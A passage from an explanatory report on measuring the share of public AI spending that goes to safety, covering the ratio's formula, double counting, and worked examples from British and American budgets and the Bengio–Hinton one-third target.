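| Keep only the half used for AI | 60 | 535 | 11.2% |
| Add safety's tenth of that half | 67.5 | 535 | 12.6% |

Adding the machine's cost without adjustment cuts the ratio by more than half. If the analyst spreads the cost, removes the work unrelated to AI and credits safety with its share, the ratio returns almost to its original value.

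There is a simple reason for this. Let *S* be safety spending, *T* total AI spending, *C* the yearly cost of the added AI computing and *s* the share of that computing used for safety. The new ratio is:

(*S* + *s* × *C*) ÷ (*T* + *C*)

The new ratio equals the old ratio, *S* ÷ *T*, exactly when *s* = *S* ÷ *T*. In the example, safety starts with 13 per cent of the money and gets 10 per cent of the computing, so the ratio falls a little. If safety researchers got 20 per cent of the computing, the ratio would rise to 14 per cent despite the larger denominator.

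Records of who used the machine are therefore more useful than its price, but the analyst also needs to know who paid for the time. If the AI Security Institute buys time on the machine out of its £60 million, the numerator already includes that cost. Adding the institute's share of the machine's cost to the numerator would count the money twice, as would adding the machine's full cost to a denominator that already includes the institute's payment.

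The rule is hard to apply to chip factories. A factory sells its chips to designers, who sell processors to cloud companies, and some of those companies rent computing time to safety researchers. Nobody tracks a subsidy that far, so an analyst would have to make an assumption, such as that safety's share of the chips equals its share of computing time, and the result would mostly reflect that assumption. This is another reason to report chip subsidies on a separate line.

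Defence and equity need the same treatment as computing. If the denominator includes military AI research, for example, the numerator should include the armed forces' own work on making autonomous systems reliable.

### Published comparisons and what they divide by

Governments and news reports sometimes give a safety figure alongside a larger AI figure without calculating the ratio. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £2 billion for Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240 million, or 12 per cent, would go to the AI Security Institute. This comparison is better than most because both sums come from the same settlement and cover the same planning period.

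But the £2 billion covers more than research. It includes about £1 billion to expand public AI computing and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies.

| What the £240 million is divided by | Denominator (£ million) | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | 2,000 | 12% |
| The plan without the Sovereign AI Unit | 1,500 | 16% |
| The plan without the unit or the computing | 500 | 48% |
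| UKRI's AI funding plus the institute | 1,840 | 13% |

The 48 per cent figure is arithmetically correct if the whole £1 billion for computing comes out of the £2 billion and the institute's £240 million contains no computing costs. Even then, it would describe British policy poorly, because it leaves out nearly all the AI research that UKRI funds. The 12 and 13 per cent figures are close only by coincidence, because their denominators contain mostly different spending.

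The autumn Budget of 2026 produced a less useful comparison. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together. A reader could take most of this for safety money. HM Treasury had listed four items under AI security a few days earlier, which were presumably part of the same package:

- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £165 million for biosecurity
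- £60 million for a national cyber shield
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems.

The institute's funding is about 17 per cent of £700 million, while the four items together are 59 per cent. The lower figure fits the usual meaning of AI safety much better. The cyber shield and the vulnerability centre use AI to defend other computer systems, which doesn't make the AI itself safer. The biosecurity funding includes £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures that would be worth having even without AI. Some of the rest might count as AI safety, because AI could help people make biological weapons and the new laboratory is meant to detect biological threats.

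OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of free access to their models. This support is private, so it doesn't belong in the numerator or denominator of a public spending ratio.

Some researchers have proposed a ratio as a target. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. This names the right kind of denominator, because it rules out chip factories and office software. It still leaves a wide range of possible bills:

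- For the United States, a third is $1.3 billion of the agencies' own research budgets for fiscal 2024, or about $8.4 billion of the OECD-style estimate for 2023.
- For the EU, a third of public AI R&D in 2023 is €1.8 billion.
- For Britain, a third of the £460 million a year in the earlier calculation is about £153 million.

CAISI's $10 million is less than 1 per cent of what the United States would have to spend to meet the target, even on the smaller estimate. The British institute's £60 million is about two fifths of what Britain would have to spend. But "ethical use" covers more than either body's work, so counting all the qualifying research would put both governments closer to the target.

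### What a ratio has to state

A reader can check a safety ratio with six facts: the country, the year, the activities counted on each side, the stage the money has reached, and how the calculation treats defence and equity. The table gives these facts for the two ratios based on 2026 research money.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2026/27 | Fiscal 2026 |
| Safety activities | Everything the AI Security Institute does | Everything CAISI does, including promotion of American AI |
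| AI activities | UKRI funding aimed directly at AI, plus the institute | AI R&D reported by federal agencies |
| Stage of the money | Planned on both sides | Maximum appropriation divided by a budget request |
| Defence | Left out | $636 million in the denominator |
| Equity | Sovereign AI Unit left out | Left out |
| Safety ratio | 13% | 0.35% |

The American ratio divides money Congress has approved by money the president requested. Final research budgets have tended to exceed requests, so the true ratio could be lower. If agencies ended up with $3.9 billion for AI research, as in fiscal 2024, CAISI's $10 million would be 0.26 per cent of that.

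The year matters most when the denominator comes from an announcement. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). CAISI's $10 million is 0.2 per cent of the annual amount if the $5 billion is for a single year, and 1 per cent if it is spread evenly over five.
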